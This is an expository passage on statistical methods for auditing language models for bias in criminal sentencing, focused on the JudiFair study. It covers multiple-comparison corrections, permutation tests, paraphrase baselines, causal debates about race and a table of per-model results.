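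Hu and colleagues' summary table is easy to misread because it lists the number of biased attributes next to p-values that seem to be calculated from the number of significant coefficients. LFM 40B at temperature 0 and Qwen2.5 72B at temperature 1 both have 12 biased attributes, but their p-values are 0.25 and 0.029, respectively. The formula gives 0.25 for 12 significant coefficients and 0.029 for 16, so Qwen2.5 72B presumably has some attributes with more than one significant value.

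The test solves only part of the problem of multiple comparisons, though Xue and colleagues present it as a solution. A small p-value is evidence that at least one attribute affects the model's sentences, but it doesn't show which attributes do, in which direction or by how much. The test can also miss a serious bias if the model has no others. A model that doubled the sentences of ethnic minority defendants and was otherwise fair would have about 10 or 11 significant coefficients, which would not be unusual for a fair model.

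### When the tests are not independent

Coefficients that share a reference category are correlated. If the male variants happen to receive unusually long sentences, the coefficients for female and non-binary defendants both fall. When chance variation is equally large for every value, the correlation between two such coefficients is 0.5. The correlation between their significance indicators (1 for a significant result, 0 otherwise) is then about 0.16.

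Shared references alone hardly affect the test. They link only 37 of the 4,560 pairs of coefficients, which raises the standard deviation of the count from 2.9 to 3.1.

Correlation between attributes could matter much more, because the audit tests every attribute on the same cases. Suppose the model is about equally likely to give three or four years in some cases, and any sign of hardship, such as having no savings or being unemployed, makes three years more likely in some of them and four years more likely in others. If the sample happens to contain more cases where hardship favours three years, the coefficients for all these attributes will be negative.

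If every pair of significance indicators has the same correlation r, the standard deviation of the count is

√[N q (1 − q) (1 + (N − 1) r)].

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the count | Distance of 20 results above the expected 9.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.5 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1.1 standard deviations |

An average correlation of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic. It would require a typical pair of coefficients to have a correlation of about 0.4, which is hard to believe for pairs such as the season of the crime and the prosecutor's religion. But even an average correlation of 0.01, which requires only about 0.13 between the coefficients themselves, weakens the evidence considerably. Phi 4's 48 significant coefficients would be four standard deviations above the expected number even at 0.1. The conclusion is less secure for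 models with about 20 significant coefficients.

Nobody has published the true correlations, but Hu and colleagues' data would be enough to estimate them. A researcher can calculate the 96 differences in log sentence for every case and see which ones rise and fall together. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, gives a formula for how much the number of false results varies, given the correlations between tests.

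Geneticists have long dealt with this problem because they test thousands of related genes at once. In a simulation in *Controlling bias and inflation in epigenome- and transcriptome-wide association studies*, correlation left the average false positive rate almost unchanged, at 4% instead of 5%, but raised its standard deviation from 0.3 to 3 percentage points. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* reports that tests of whole groups of genes give more false positives when the genes in a group are correlated, and recommends resampling methods that preserve the correlation.

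Hu and colleagues also run a Bernoulli test on the combined results of all their models. This adds another source of dependence, because the models receive the same cases and inserted sentences, and some are closely related, such as Gemini Flash 1.5 and its smaller 8B version.

### Attributes with more values

Hu and colleagues count an attribute as biased if any of its values has a significant coefficient. An attribute with two values has one coefficient and therefore a 10% chance of a false positive. Religion has four values and three coefficients. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Because they share a reference category, the chance is about 24%.

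Chance alone would therefore make about nine of the 65 attributes look biased, rather than the 6.5 that a 10% rate suggests. Personal characteristics would be affected more because they tend to have more values than features of the crime or the procedure. About 15% of them would look biased by chance, compared with 12% of the rest. A joint test avoids this problem.

### Finding out which effects are real

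The strictest approach is to control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of even one false positive. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to do this, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.1/96, or about 0.001. Many real but modest effects would not meet this threshold.

A less strict alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which

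p_(k) ≤ (k / N) × Q,

and accepts the first k results. Q is the false discovery rate that the researcher is willing to tolerate.

DeepSeek R1 32B has 25 significant coefficients at a temperature of zero. Since chance would produce about 9.6, more than a third of them could be false. With Q set to 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps only four: the defendant's ethnicity, the defendant's gender, the higher court and the victim's ethnicity. The victim's ethnicity passes so narrowly that the result depends on how Hu and colleagues rounded its p-value. The Bonferroni correction would keep only the defendant's ethnicity. For Phi 4, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps 37 of 48. The Bernoulli test does not show this difference between the models, because its published p-value is 0 for both.

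Other audits of language models use this correction. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) applies it to 330 tests, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) combines it with confidence intervals in an audit of hiring.

According to *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026), methods of this kind control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent, and many also do so under some forms of dependence. But that guarantee is about the average over many possible datasets, so results from a single dataset can still be misleading. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) took measurements of about 65 substances produced by the body's metabolism and shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. The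 Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found nothing significant in about 96% of the shuffled datasets, but in the others it sometimes declared as many as 85% of the substances significant. A long list of significant results therefore doesn't prove that any of them are real, at least when the tests are strongly correlated.

### Shuffling values within each case

A *permutation test* can allow for the correlations without a formula. If the defendant's gender makes no systematic difference, the researcher can swap the sentences of the male and female variants in randomly chosen cases and get an equally plausible dataset. The researcher does this a few thousand times, running all the regressions each time, to see how many significant results chance produces.

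The swaps must preserve the correlation between attributes, so the researcher should toss one coin per case and, on tails, reverse the sign of the differences for all 65 attributes together. Tossing a separate coin for each attribute would remove the correlation and bring back the independence assumption. For attributes with three or four values, the equivalent step is to reverse the sign of each variant's deviation from the case average.

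The researcher then replaces the binomial p-value with the share of shuffled datasets that have at least as many significant results as the real one. To identify individual effects, the researcher can record the largest test statistic in each shuffled dataset and accept only the coefficients from the real dataset whose statistics exceed 95% of these maxima. This keeps the family-wise error rate at about 5%.

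*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to look for interactions between identities, such as gender and sexual orientation, in how models rated the personalities of invented Indian people. The researchers tested 738 pairs of identity values. They also checked the method on artificial datasets that contained no interactions, and it produced a false positive in 8.7% of them, against a target of 5%. When they rounded the artificial data to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire scale, the figure rose to 20%, partly because rounding itself creates small interactions.

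They also tried the more common approach of shuffling people's identities, with a rule that flags pairs further from the average than either identity alone. This produced an average of 66 false positives per dataset. The shuffling removed the separate effects of gender and orientation as well as any interaction, so it tested whether identity mattered at all. A sentencing auditor testing for interactions would need to keep the separate effects in the shuffled data.

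### Multilevel models

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend a *multilevel model* and reject the idea that researchers should focus on avoiding false positives. The model estimates all the effects together and pulls the estimates towards each other, moving the less precise ones further.

Suppose the true effects of JudiFair's attributes are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. A coefficient of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01 would shrink to 0.04. A coefficient of the same size with a standard error of 0.04 would shrink to 0.01, because it was probably large mainly by chance.

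This approach estimates every effect instead of listing only the ones that stand out, which seems more useful to a court deciding whether to use a model. However, the results depend on which effects the researcher groups together. The approach may shrink an unusual effect, such as a strong bias against one minority, too much if most of the other attributes have almost no effect. The simplest version also treats the errors in different coefficients as independent, so a researcher would still need to model their correlation.

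### Effects too small to matter

With 1,100 cases, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. GLM 4's coefficient for defendants with household registration in another province is 0.01 (p = 0.028), which would add about 11 days to a three-year sentence. It counts as much toward the number of biased attributes as LFM 7B's coefficient of −0.513 for a judge without savings.

A researcher can avoid this by choosing, before the audit, the smallest effect worth reporting. If that is 5%, the 95% confidence interval for GLM 4's coefficient (about 0.1% to 1.9%) is evidence that the effect is too small to matter. Of Phi 4's 48 significant coefficients, only 11 are at least 0.05 in either direction, and some of those may not be reliably above the threshold. *When Names Change Verdicts* takes a similar approach to yes-or-no decisions. It tests whether a model changes its answer in more than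 5% of cases, because errors in reading the model's answers could explain a lower rate.

The right threshold depends on how the results will be used. An extra 1% may be negligible for one defendant but add up to many years in prison across thousands of cases. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate small differences between results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* warns that an effect exactly on the boundary can end up in either category. Reporting each estimate with its confidence interval lets readers apply their own threshold.

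### What the robustness checks cover

Hu and colleagues checked their results with other standard errors and without the older cases, and the results barely changed at a temperature of 0 or 1. The table shows the total number of biased attributes across 15 models at each temperature. The totals for a temperature of 1 leave out Llama 3.1 8B because two of the checks do not include it.

| Analysis | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
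|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, clustered by case | 387 | 283 |
| Robust standard errors without clustering | 387 | 283 |
| Clustered by type of crime | 393 | 295 |
| Only cases filed since 2014 | 376 | 273 |

The figures for a temperature of 1 are less reliable. For DeepSeek R1 32B, Hu and colleagues' summary table lists 13 biased attributes, but their detailed table lists 22. The breakdown of those 22 is the same as at a temperature of zero, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

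Clustering by type of crime accounts for similarities between cases of the same type, and excluding older cases addresses the selective publication of judgments. Counts for individual models shifted slightly even where the total stayed the same. Without clustering, the count at a temperature of zero fell from 25 to 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and rose by one for three other models.

These checks make the same 96 comparisons for each model, mostly using the same answers. If correlated errors produced a cluster of false positives in the main analysis, most of them would probably reappear in every check. The separate check that includes life and death sentences has the same limitation. To test the independence assumption, a researcher would need to measure the correlations or shuffle the sentences within each case.

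## Whether the edit changes only the attribute

A regression can show that a model gives different sentences to the male and female variants of a case, but not that gender causes the difference, because the variants also differ in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace argue that every audit of this kind has this problem. A researcher can only change the defendant's gender by changing words, and there are many ways to do that, such as writing "Defendant is female", writing "The defendant is a woman", or changing the pronouns throughout the file. A model may respond differently to each.

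An edit that changes an attribute in a case file is a *compound treatment* because it combines the attribute with the words that express it. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if every way of stating gender affects the model equally, an assumption statisticians call *treatment variation irrelevance*. Even when the edit changes only one word, the researcher does not know what else it changed in how the model interprets the file.

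### Comparing the edit with a harmless rewording

Yang and colleagues compare each attribute edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text but keeps its meaning. They count only the attribute edit's extra effect on the output as evidence about the attribute. They use this *paraphrase baseline* instead of trying to separate the attribute from its wording. For each text, they calculate the share of tokens that the attribute edit changes, then have a language model reword about the same share of the original. In one 58-token question about arm pain, swapping the patient's gender changed one token. The matching paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one.

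The paraphrase used for comparison has to change about as much text as the attribute edit, because larger rewordings change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether patients could manage their condition at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when the paraphrase affected 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it affected 60%.

The first test used 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which gender was not clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing changed 14.1%, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). In a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04). Gender did seem to affect that model's answers, but far fewer than 7.4% of them.

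Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. The researchers tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding expressive words such as "really". Testing each edit on each question with two models and five measures of change made 120 tests. After a correction for multiple testing, only five showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrase, all for expressive language in the smaller model. Neither gender edit did so in any test. However, with only 100 descriptions and a significance threshold of about 0.004 for each test, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

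Repeating an identical prompt is a weaker check than paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues looked at 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them more than paraphrasing did on any measure. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the two tests may explain some of this gap. Still, it suggests that an auditor who sends identical copies of a case file will measure only part of the variation unrelated to the attribute.

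Real effects can still exceed the baseline. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer changed in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. The researchers also found a real bias after accounting for the baseline in a test with 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. This shift was consistently in one direction, but it rarely changed the answer because the models were usually very confident. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

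### A test of size can miss direction

Yang and colleagues also tested two Llama 3.1 models on the 70 decision questions that Tamkin and colleagues had used to audit Claude 2.0. They compared 14 other descriptions of the person with the original reference description, a white 60-year-old man. In the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average, and describing them as 100 years old lowered it by 0.72. None of the 14 differences significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline, as the smallest p-value was 0.007 and the corrected threshold was 0.0036.

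These tests, like the inconsistency rate, ignore the direction of a change, so their results don't show that the models have no demographic bias. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log odds by 2 in half of the questions and lowers them by 2 in the other half, while describing the person as Black raises them by 1 in every question. The paraphrase causes larger changes, so the race edit fails the test, even though it favours Black people every time and the paraphrase has no effect on average.

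The results do not rule out a pattern like this, because they include no average change in direction for the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues used a directional regression for the biographies but considered it less suitable here, since each contrast compares two categories instead of reversing a single edit. They also note that a result for Llama does not contradict the original finding for Claude.

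### What this means for sentencing results

The inconsistency rate in JudiFair has the same weakness as the 14.9% figure for MedQA. Hu and colleagues report an average rate of more than 15% at a temperature of zero, without a paraphrase baseline. Some of the inconsistency may be due to the attributes, but we can't tell how much from the rate alone.

Finding out would take relatively few queries. JudiFair's inserted sentences often differ by only one or two words, so the same rewordings could serve as a baseline for many attributes. Five rewordings of each of the 1,100 judgments would take 5,500 queries per model, about 3% of the number in the full audit. As with identical copies, the baseline needs as many versions of each file as the attribute has values.

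The audit should compare the two edits on the same cases. Suppose that changing the defendant's gender changes the sentence in 150 of 1,000 cases, and rewording changes it in 140. If 90 cases change under both edits, then 60 change only with gender and 50 only with rewording. The standard error of the difference is about √(60 + 50), or 10.5 cases. The difference of 10 cases is less than one standard error, so it is not good evidence that changing gender affects sentences more often than rewording does.

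A regression coefficient is better protected because it keeps the direction of each change. If the new words happen to lengthen the sentence in some cases and shorten it in others, these changes mostly cancel out. But the words may also have an effect that is the same in every case:

estimated coefficient = effect of the attribute + average effect of the wording + chance error.

Adding cases reduces the chance error but doesn't change the wording effect. Clustering by case also doesn't remove a wording effect that is the same in every case.

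*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an older example of a rewording that pushed decisions mostly one way. The researchers used a small language model, trained on earlier cases, to predict whether a state had violated someone's rights in each of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. But when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", and only 7% changed in the other direction. They had checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning.

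An auditor can look for a wording effect by stating the attribute in several ways. In this invented example, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.01:

| How the variants state gender | Coefficient for female |
|---|---|
| "Defendant is male" or "Defendant is female" | −0.06 |
| "The defendant is a man" or "The defendant is a woman" | −0.01 |
| "Defendant's gender: male" or "Defendant's gender: female" | −0.05 |
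| "Mr" or "Ms" before the defendant's surname | 0.00 |
| "he" or "she" throughout the file | −0.03 |

An auditor who tried only the first wording would find an effect six standard errors from zero, but would detect no effect with only the fourth. The average effect across the five wordings is −0.03. If the wordings are a sample of the ways a file might state gender, that average has a standard error of 0.011 and a p-value of about 0.06. JudiFair uses one wording for each value, so its standard errors do not include the uncertainty from the choice of wording.

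### When the inserted sentence contradicts the file

A sentence that JudiFair inserts, such as "Defendant is female", can contradict the rest of the case file. Hu and colleagues write that they tell the model to follow the inserted sentence, but the five general rules in their published prompt do not include this instruction.

Contradictions matter mainly when they are more common in some variants than in others. If most of the original defendants are men, most of the contradictions will be in the female variants. Likewise, if most are Han Chinese, the ethnic minority variants will contain more contradictions than the Han ones. The coefficients would then include the effect of the contradictions, though this is an inference from the design rather than a finding.

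A simple model shows how large the problem could be. Let m be the share of original defendants who are men, β the true effect of "female", and δ the effect of a contradiction on the log sentence. Assume that every change of gender creates a contradiction. A share m of the female variants then contains one, as does a share 1 − m of the male variants, so

coefficient for female = β + δ × (2m − 1).

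If 80% of the defendants are men and a contradiction shortens sentences by 5%, perhaps because the model treats the evidence as less reliable, the coefficient for women is about −0.03 even when gender itself has no effect. If 90% are Han, the coefficient for minority defendants is about −0.04 for the same reason. The audit would report leniency towards women and minorities when the model is only lenient towards defendants with contradictory files. If contradictions lengthened sentences instead, the model would appear biased against both groups.

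Contradictions can also hide a bias. If the model ignores the inserted sentence whenever "his wife" appears later in the file, it treats the supposedly female defendant as a man, and the estimated effect of gender shrinks towards zero.

To test for this, an auditor can estimate the coefficient separately for files that originally described men and files that originally described women. In the first group, the contradiction is in the female variant, so the coefficient is β + δ. In the second, it is in the male variant, so the coefficient is β − δ. If the results are −0.06 and +0.02, their average gives the effect of gender, β = −0.02, and half their difference gives the effect of the contradiction, δ = −0.04. If 80% of the files originally described men, the ordinary regression would have given −0.044, more than twice the effect of gender.

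LEEC, the source of the judgments, records the defendant's gender and ethnicity, so Hu and colleagues could run this test without new queries. But the women and men may have committed different offences, and the true effect of gender may depend on the offence. The auditor should therefore compare the two groups within each type of crime that has enough cases.

A second test is to insert a contradiction unrelated to the defendant, such as a line saying the trial began on a Tuesday when the file says Monday. If the model's criminal sentences change in a consistent direction, the model is reacting to contradiction itself. The most direct solution is to correct every pronoun and family relationship in a few hundred files by hand, then check whether the coefficient stays the same.

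### What else the attribute tells the model

Even in a consistent file, a new value may change what the model infers about the rest of the case. Survey researchers have the same problem with people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a survey that describes a hypothetical country as "a democracy", which also changes where respondents think the country is. If they then become less willing to support a war against it, the reason may be its supposed location rather than its form of government. An experiment has *information equivalence* if its versions differ only in what people believe about the attribute under study.

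Changing the court level probably changes more than that one attribute, since a higher court suggests a more serious crime. An auditor can check this by asking the model, in a separate query that doesn't request a sentence, to rate the severity of the victim's injuries from 0 to 10. If the ratings are higher for an intermediate court than for a primary court, the edit has changed more than the court level.

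Stating the missing facts in every variant only partly solves the problem. Dafoe and colleagues found that adding background details to a scenario made respondents' beliefs about those details and closely related ones more similar, but not their beliefs about others. A file that specifies the victim's injuries may therefore still leave the model to infer how much planning went into the crime.

They also tried building a natural experiment into the scenario, so that chance determines the attribute. In a sentencing audit that changes which court hears the case, both variants could mention that a flood had damaged the primary court. In one, the court reopens in time for the trial. In the other, an intermediate court takes over all of its cases. The model then has a reason for the higher court that has nothing to do with the crime. This can make a wide range of the model's beliefs about the two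 cases more similar, but the model might react to the flood, or the case might no longer resemble an ordinary judgment.

Whether an auditor should remove such inferences depends on the attribute. A model that gives longer sentences in higher courts because it infers that the injuries were worse is making a questionable guess about the evidence. But if it gives longer sentences to ethnic minority defendants because it infers that they are more dangerous, that inference is the prejudice the audit is meant to detect. Stating in every file that the defendant poses no danger might remove the difference, but real files don't contain that statement. For personal characteristics, the auditor should therefore report the effect in ordinary files first, and use added facts only to investigate the cause.

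### Stating what usually goes unsaid

People rarely mention some values of an attribute, so stating them can distort the comparison between groups. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into sentences such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". They trained ten language models to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and tested six models by prompting alone.

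The models often treated "White" as a negative label. On one of the three sets of sentences, most of the ten trained models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. On the job descriptions, which are all neutral, every trained model was less likely to misclassify a sentence as positive if it contained "White".

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is a real bias against White people. They attribute it to *markedness*, writers' tendency to state a characteristic only when it differs from what they assume to be normal. American writers often mention that someone is Black but omit that someone is White, so "White cartoonist" is an odd phrase for a model trained on their texts. They found similar irregularities for gender and sexuality groups that usually go unmentioned. However, proving this explanation would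 probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels everyone consistently, which they have not done. The models may instead have learned negative associations with the word "White" from the passages in which it does appear.

In JudiFair, markedness is probably a smaller problem for the defendant's gender than for sexual orientation, where hardly any real file would contain the reference sentence, "Defendant is heterosexual". Suppose a model gives these sentences:

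| What the file states | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing about sexual orientation | 30 months |
| Defendant is heterosexual | 33 months |
| Defendant is homosexual | 31 months |

In practice, a heterosexual defendant's file usually doesn't mention orientation, so that defendant gets 30 months, while a homosexual defendant whose orientation comes up in the evidence gets 31. This is the comparison that matters in court, and the published contrast would have the wrong sign for it. The contrast looks like leniency because the homosexual defendant gets two months less than the reference.

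Kohankhaki and colleagues also suggest testing a version without the label, but warn that it is not a pure measure of the majority group, because the model may associate it with a mixture of people. The unlabeled version still has a clear practical meaning in a sentencing audit, since it is the file the court would normally have.

### Whether race can change on its own

A deeper objection is that no edit, however careful, could change race and nothing else. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that researchers commonly treat audit studies as the best way to detect discrimination. These studies, American law and many measures of algorithmic fairness all rely on the idea that discrimination has occurred if a person would have been treated differently had they been of another race, with everything else the same.

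In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues against the model of discrimination that treats race as something a researcher could add to or remove from otherwise identical people. On her account, social meanings and practices make up racial categories, so there is no raceless person underneath to hold constant. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) similarly objects that the usual comparison in machine learning fairness research reduces race to skin colour and ignores how race shapes the rest of a person's life.

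A defendant's race may have affected where they grew up, which school they attended and how often the police stopped them. If the auditor changes only the racial label, the case file may describe a life that few people of the new race have had, but if the auditor also changes the neighbourhood, the school and the criminal record, the variants differ in facts that the law considers relevant.

Kohler-Hausmann concludes that causal comparisons cannot by themselves identify discrimination. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. Deciding whether a sentence is discriminatory requires an account of what the racial category means in the society concerned and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly, given that meaning.

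*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* reviews the two main replies from researchers who want to keep the causal approach and finds both inadequate. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of perceived race, because a researcher can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race but not the race itself. In 2016, Sen and Wasow proposed treating race as a cluster of components, some of which researchers can vary separately. In a case file, these might include a name, a dialect or a place of residence.

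The first reply fits a language model audit well. The model receives only the text of a case, so an audit can measure its response to a signal of race without defining race. The finding that Mistral NeMo gives ethnic minority defendants shorter sentences is therefore a claim about how the model responds to two texts, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The finding holds whether or not ethnicity can be separated from the rest of a person's life.

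The claim that a sentence about ethnicity changed the prison term is narrower than the claim that the model discriminates by ethnicity, which also requires the kind of moral and social argument that Kohler-Hausmann describes. In later work, Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the American legal term for treating someone differently because of race. They stress that such studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. Auditors can avoid overstating their results by naming the signal they changed.

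### Two control edits

Because of the wording problems, an audit needs a control edit that should not affect the model's output. It also needs one that should, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a fair model from one that ignores the case file. For example, a model that gave every thief 12 months would have a gender coefficient of zero.

For the first control, the auditor rewords something unrelated to the attribute without changing the meaning. A lawyer should check that the crime sounds no milder or worse than before. Yang and colleagues warn that if a paraphrase changes the meaning, the baseline becomes too high and may hide a real effect of the attribute.

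For the second, the auditor changes a fact that the law says should affect the sentence. Adding a recent conviction for the same offence is a good choice because its direction is clear. These invented results for two models show how the controls work together:

| Edit | Model A: sentences changed | Model A: average change | Model B: sentences changed | Model B: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
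| Reword one phrase | 14% | 0.0 months | 14% | 0.0 months |
| Change male to female | 15% | −0.4 months | 15% | 0.0 months |
| Add an earlier conviction | 70% | +3.0 months | 16% | +0.1 months |

Changing the defendant's gender alters Model A's sentences about as often as rewording the case does, but changing gender tends to shift them in one direction. The average shift is 13% of the effect of an earlier conviction, a comparison that is more informative to a judge than a logarithm. Model B appears fairer because its gender effect is zero, but it also hardly responds to an earlier conviction, so the zero is not a reason to trust it with sentencing.

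A legally relevant edit can also expose errors in individual cases. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 American suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made some of the records worse, for example by adding earlier crimes or changing the current charge from a misdemeanour to a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. The researchers could tell that at least one decision in each of these pairs was wrong without knowing which. The model is now several generations old, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about current systems, but the same test can be used on them unchanged.

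In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from an American city to predict what would happen at the next hearing, such as a guilty plea or a decision on bail. They then changed one fact about the defendant at a time. Changing the number of earlier cases, a legal fact, moved the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.32 percentage points. The demographic edits moved them less, by 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race.

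The order is reassuring but weak evidence of fairness. The model learned to predict this court's decisions, not to recommend sentences. The edits also differ in size, since a defendant can go from no earlier cases to many, while a change of race is a single step. The court clerk's notes, which contribute most to the model's accuracy, stay the same when the race field changes. If those notes indirectly reflect the defendant's race, the edit leaves that influence in place. Rosen and Culotta caution that low sensitivity to race does not show that the model is equally accurate for every group.

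A sentencing audit can compare the gender gap with the effect of a legal change more fairly by choosing a single legal change in advance, such as one earlier theft conviction in a theft case. Lawyers should decide beforehand roughly how much that conviction ought to add to the sentence. Otherwise, if the model reacts far too strongly to criminal records, any gender gap would look small by comparison.

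## What audits of sentencing have found

JudiFair is much larger than the other sentencing audits. Nearly every model it tested responded to details that should make no difference, but their outputs often shifted in opposite directions. The findings of the smaller audits add further disagreements.

### How often the sentence changed

This table combines Hu and colleagues' main results for each model. "Biased attributes" are those, out of 65, with at least one p-value below 0.1. A dash marks a figure missing from the summary tables.

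| Model | Inconsistency, temperature 0 | Inconsistency, temperature 1 | Biased attributes, temperature 0 | Biased attributes, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | 14.2% | – | 27 | – |
| GLM 4 Flash | 7.5% | – | 26 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 59.5% | 30 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 66.2% | 25 | 15 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4% | 27.8% | 30 | 20 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 10.2% | 41.7% | 33 | 22 |
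| LFM 40B | 58.8% | 78.6% | 12 | 13 |
| LFM 7B | 19.1% | 73.2% | 26 | 13 |
| Nova Lite | 18.6% | 83.7% | 23 | 18 |
| Nova Micro | 21.6% | 82.9% | 24 | 13 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 18.6% | 76.9% | 19 | 12 |
| Mistral NeMo | 11.9% | 69.9% | 25 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% | – | 26 | – |
| Phi 4 | 17.3% | 76.5% | 39 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55.1% | 74.0% | 22 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 65.7% | – | 11 |

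Hu and colleagues report an average inconsistency rate of over 15% at a temperature of zero, then give it as around 18% in the next sentence. Their 15 published rates have a simple average of 20.6% and a median of 17.3%. Excluding LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1 32B lowers the average to 15.0%.

DeepSeek R1 32B writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives a small change in the file more chances to alter the result. That may explain its high rate, but LFM 40B does not do this and is even less stable.

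At a temperature of 1, the average rises to 67%. The case files are the same, so most of the increase must come from the added randomness. Even at a temperature of 0, some of the changes are due to chance or wording.

### How many attributes affected the sentence

At a temperature of zero, the average model showed bias on 26 of the 65 attributes (40%). Chance alone would produce about nine. Overall bias was significant in 14 of the 15 models under the Bernoulli test.

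LFM 40B was the exception, with no significant overall bias, but this is little evidence that it is fair. Its sentence changed in 59% of cases, and such erratic answers make the standard errors large, so a real difference between two groups is harder to detect. At a temperature of 1, LFM 40B no longer passed the test because its p-value fell from 0.25 to 0.003, although the number of biased attributes rose only from 12 to 13. DeepSeek V3 was the only model without significant overall bias at that temperature when the threshold for each coefficient was 0.1.

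Hu and colleagues compared 12 models at temperatures 0 and 1 and found significantly fewer biased attributes at 1. Their summary figures add up to 308 biased attributes at 0 and 178 at 1. Phi 4 had the largest fall, from 39 to 12. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness hides underlying bias. This is plausible, because a gap of the same size is less likely to be significant when the answers vary more. The lower count is therefore not evidence that a court could make a model fairer by raising its temperature.

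The number of biased attributes also did not fall for every model. GLM 4, GLM 4 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B are missing from the comparison, but a more detailed table lists 31 biased attributes for each at a temperature of 1, compared with 27, 26 and 26 at zero. The whole increase is in attributes of the courtroom and the procedure. Each model's counts for the defendant, victim and crime are the same at both temperatures, which may be a copying error between the tables.

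Hu and colleagues also report that models with higher inconsistency rates have fewer biased attributes (p = 0.013), which seems to support their explanation. But this result depends heavily on the same two erratic models, LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1 32B. The correlation is −0.62 with all 15 models and only −0.24 without those two, which is easily compatible with chance (p = 0.44).

### Size, release date and country

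Newer models were not clearly fairer (p = 0.66 for the relation between release date and the number of biased attributes). However, the models all came out between January 2024 and January 2025, which is a short period in which to look for a trend.

The evidence on model size is also thin. Only 11 of the 15 models tested at a temperature of zero have published parameter counts, which range from 7 to 72 billion. Hu and colleagues found no clear relation between size and the number of biased attributes. Larger models tended to be more inconsistent, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.084), and the two erratic models are among the larger ones. DeepSeek V3 is far larger, at 671 billion parameters, but the summary covers it only at a temperature of 1.

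A model's country of origin made almost no difference to how many biased attributes it had on Chinese judgments. The five Chinese models averaged 26.0, and the nine that Hu and colleagues list as American averaged 26.4. Hu and colleagues repeat the conclusion that size, release date and country had no significant effect in the abstract of the version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

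### Which attributes mattered, and in which direction

Two models may respond to the same detail in opposite ways, which a count of biased attributes doesn't show. The next table gives the number of models with a significant coefficient in each direction at a temperature of zero. The percentages are converted from the published coefficients.

| Contrast | Models with longer sentences | Models with shorter sentences | Range of differences |
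|---|---|---|---|
| Higher court rather than primary court | 11 | 0 | +2% to +10% |
| Restrictions on the defendant before trial rather than none | 8 | 1 | −4% to +10% |
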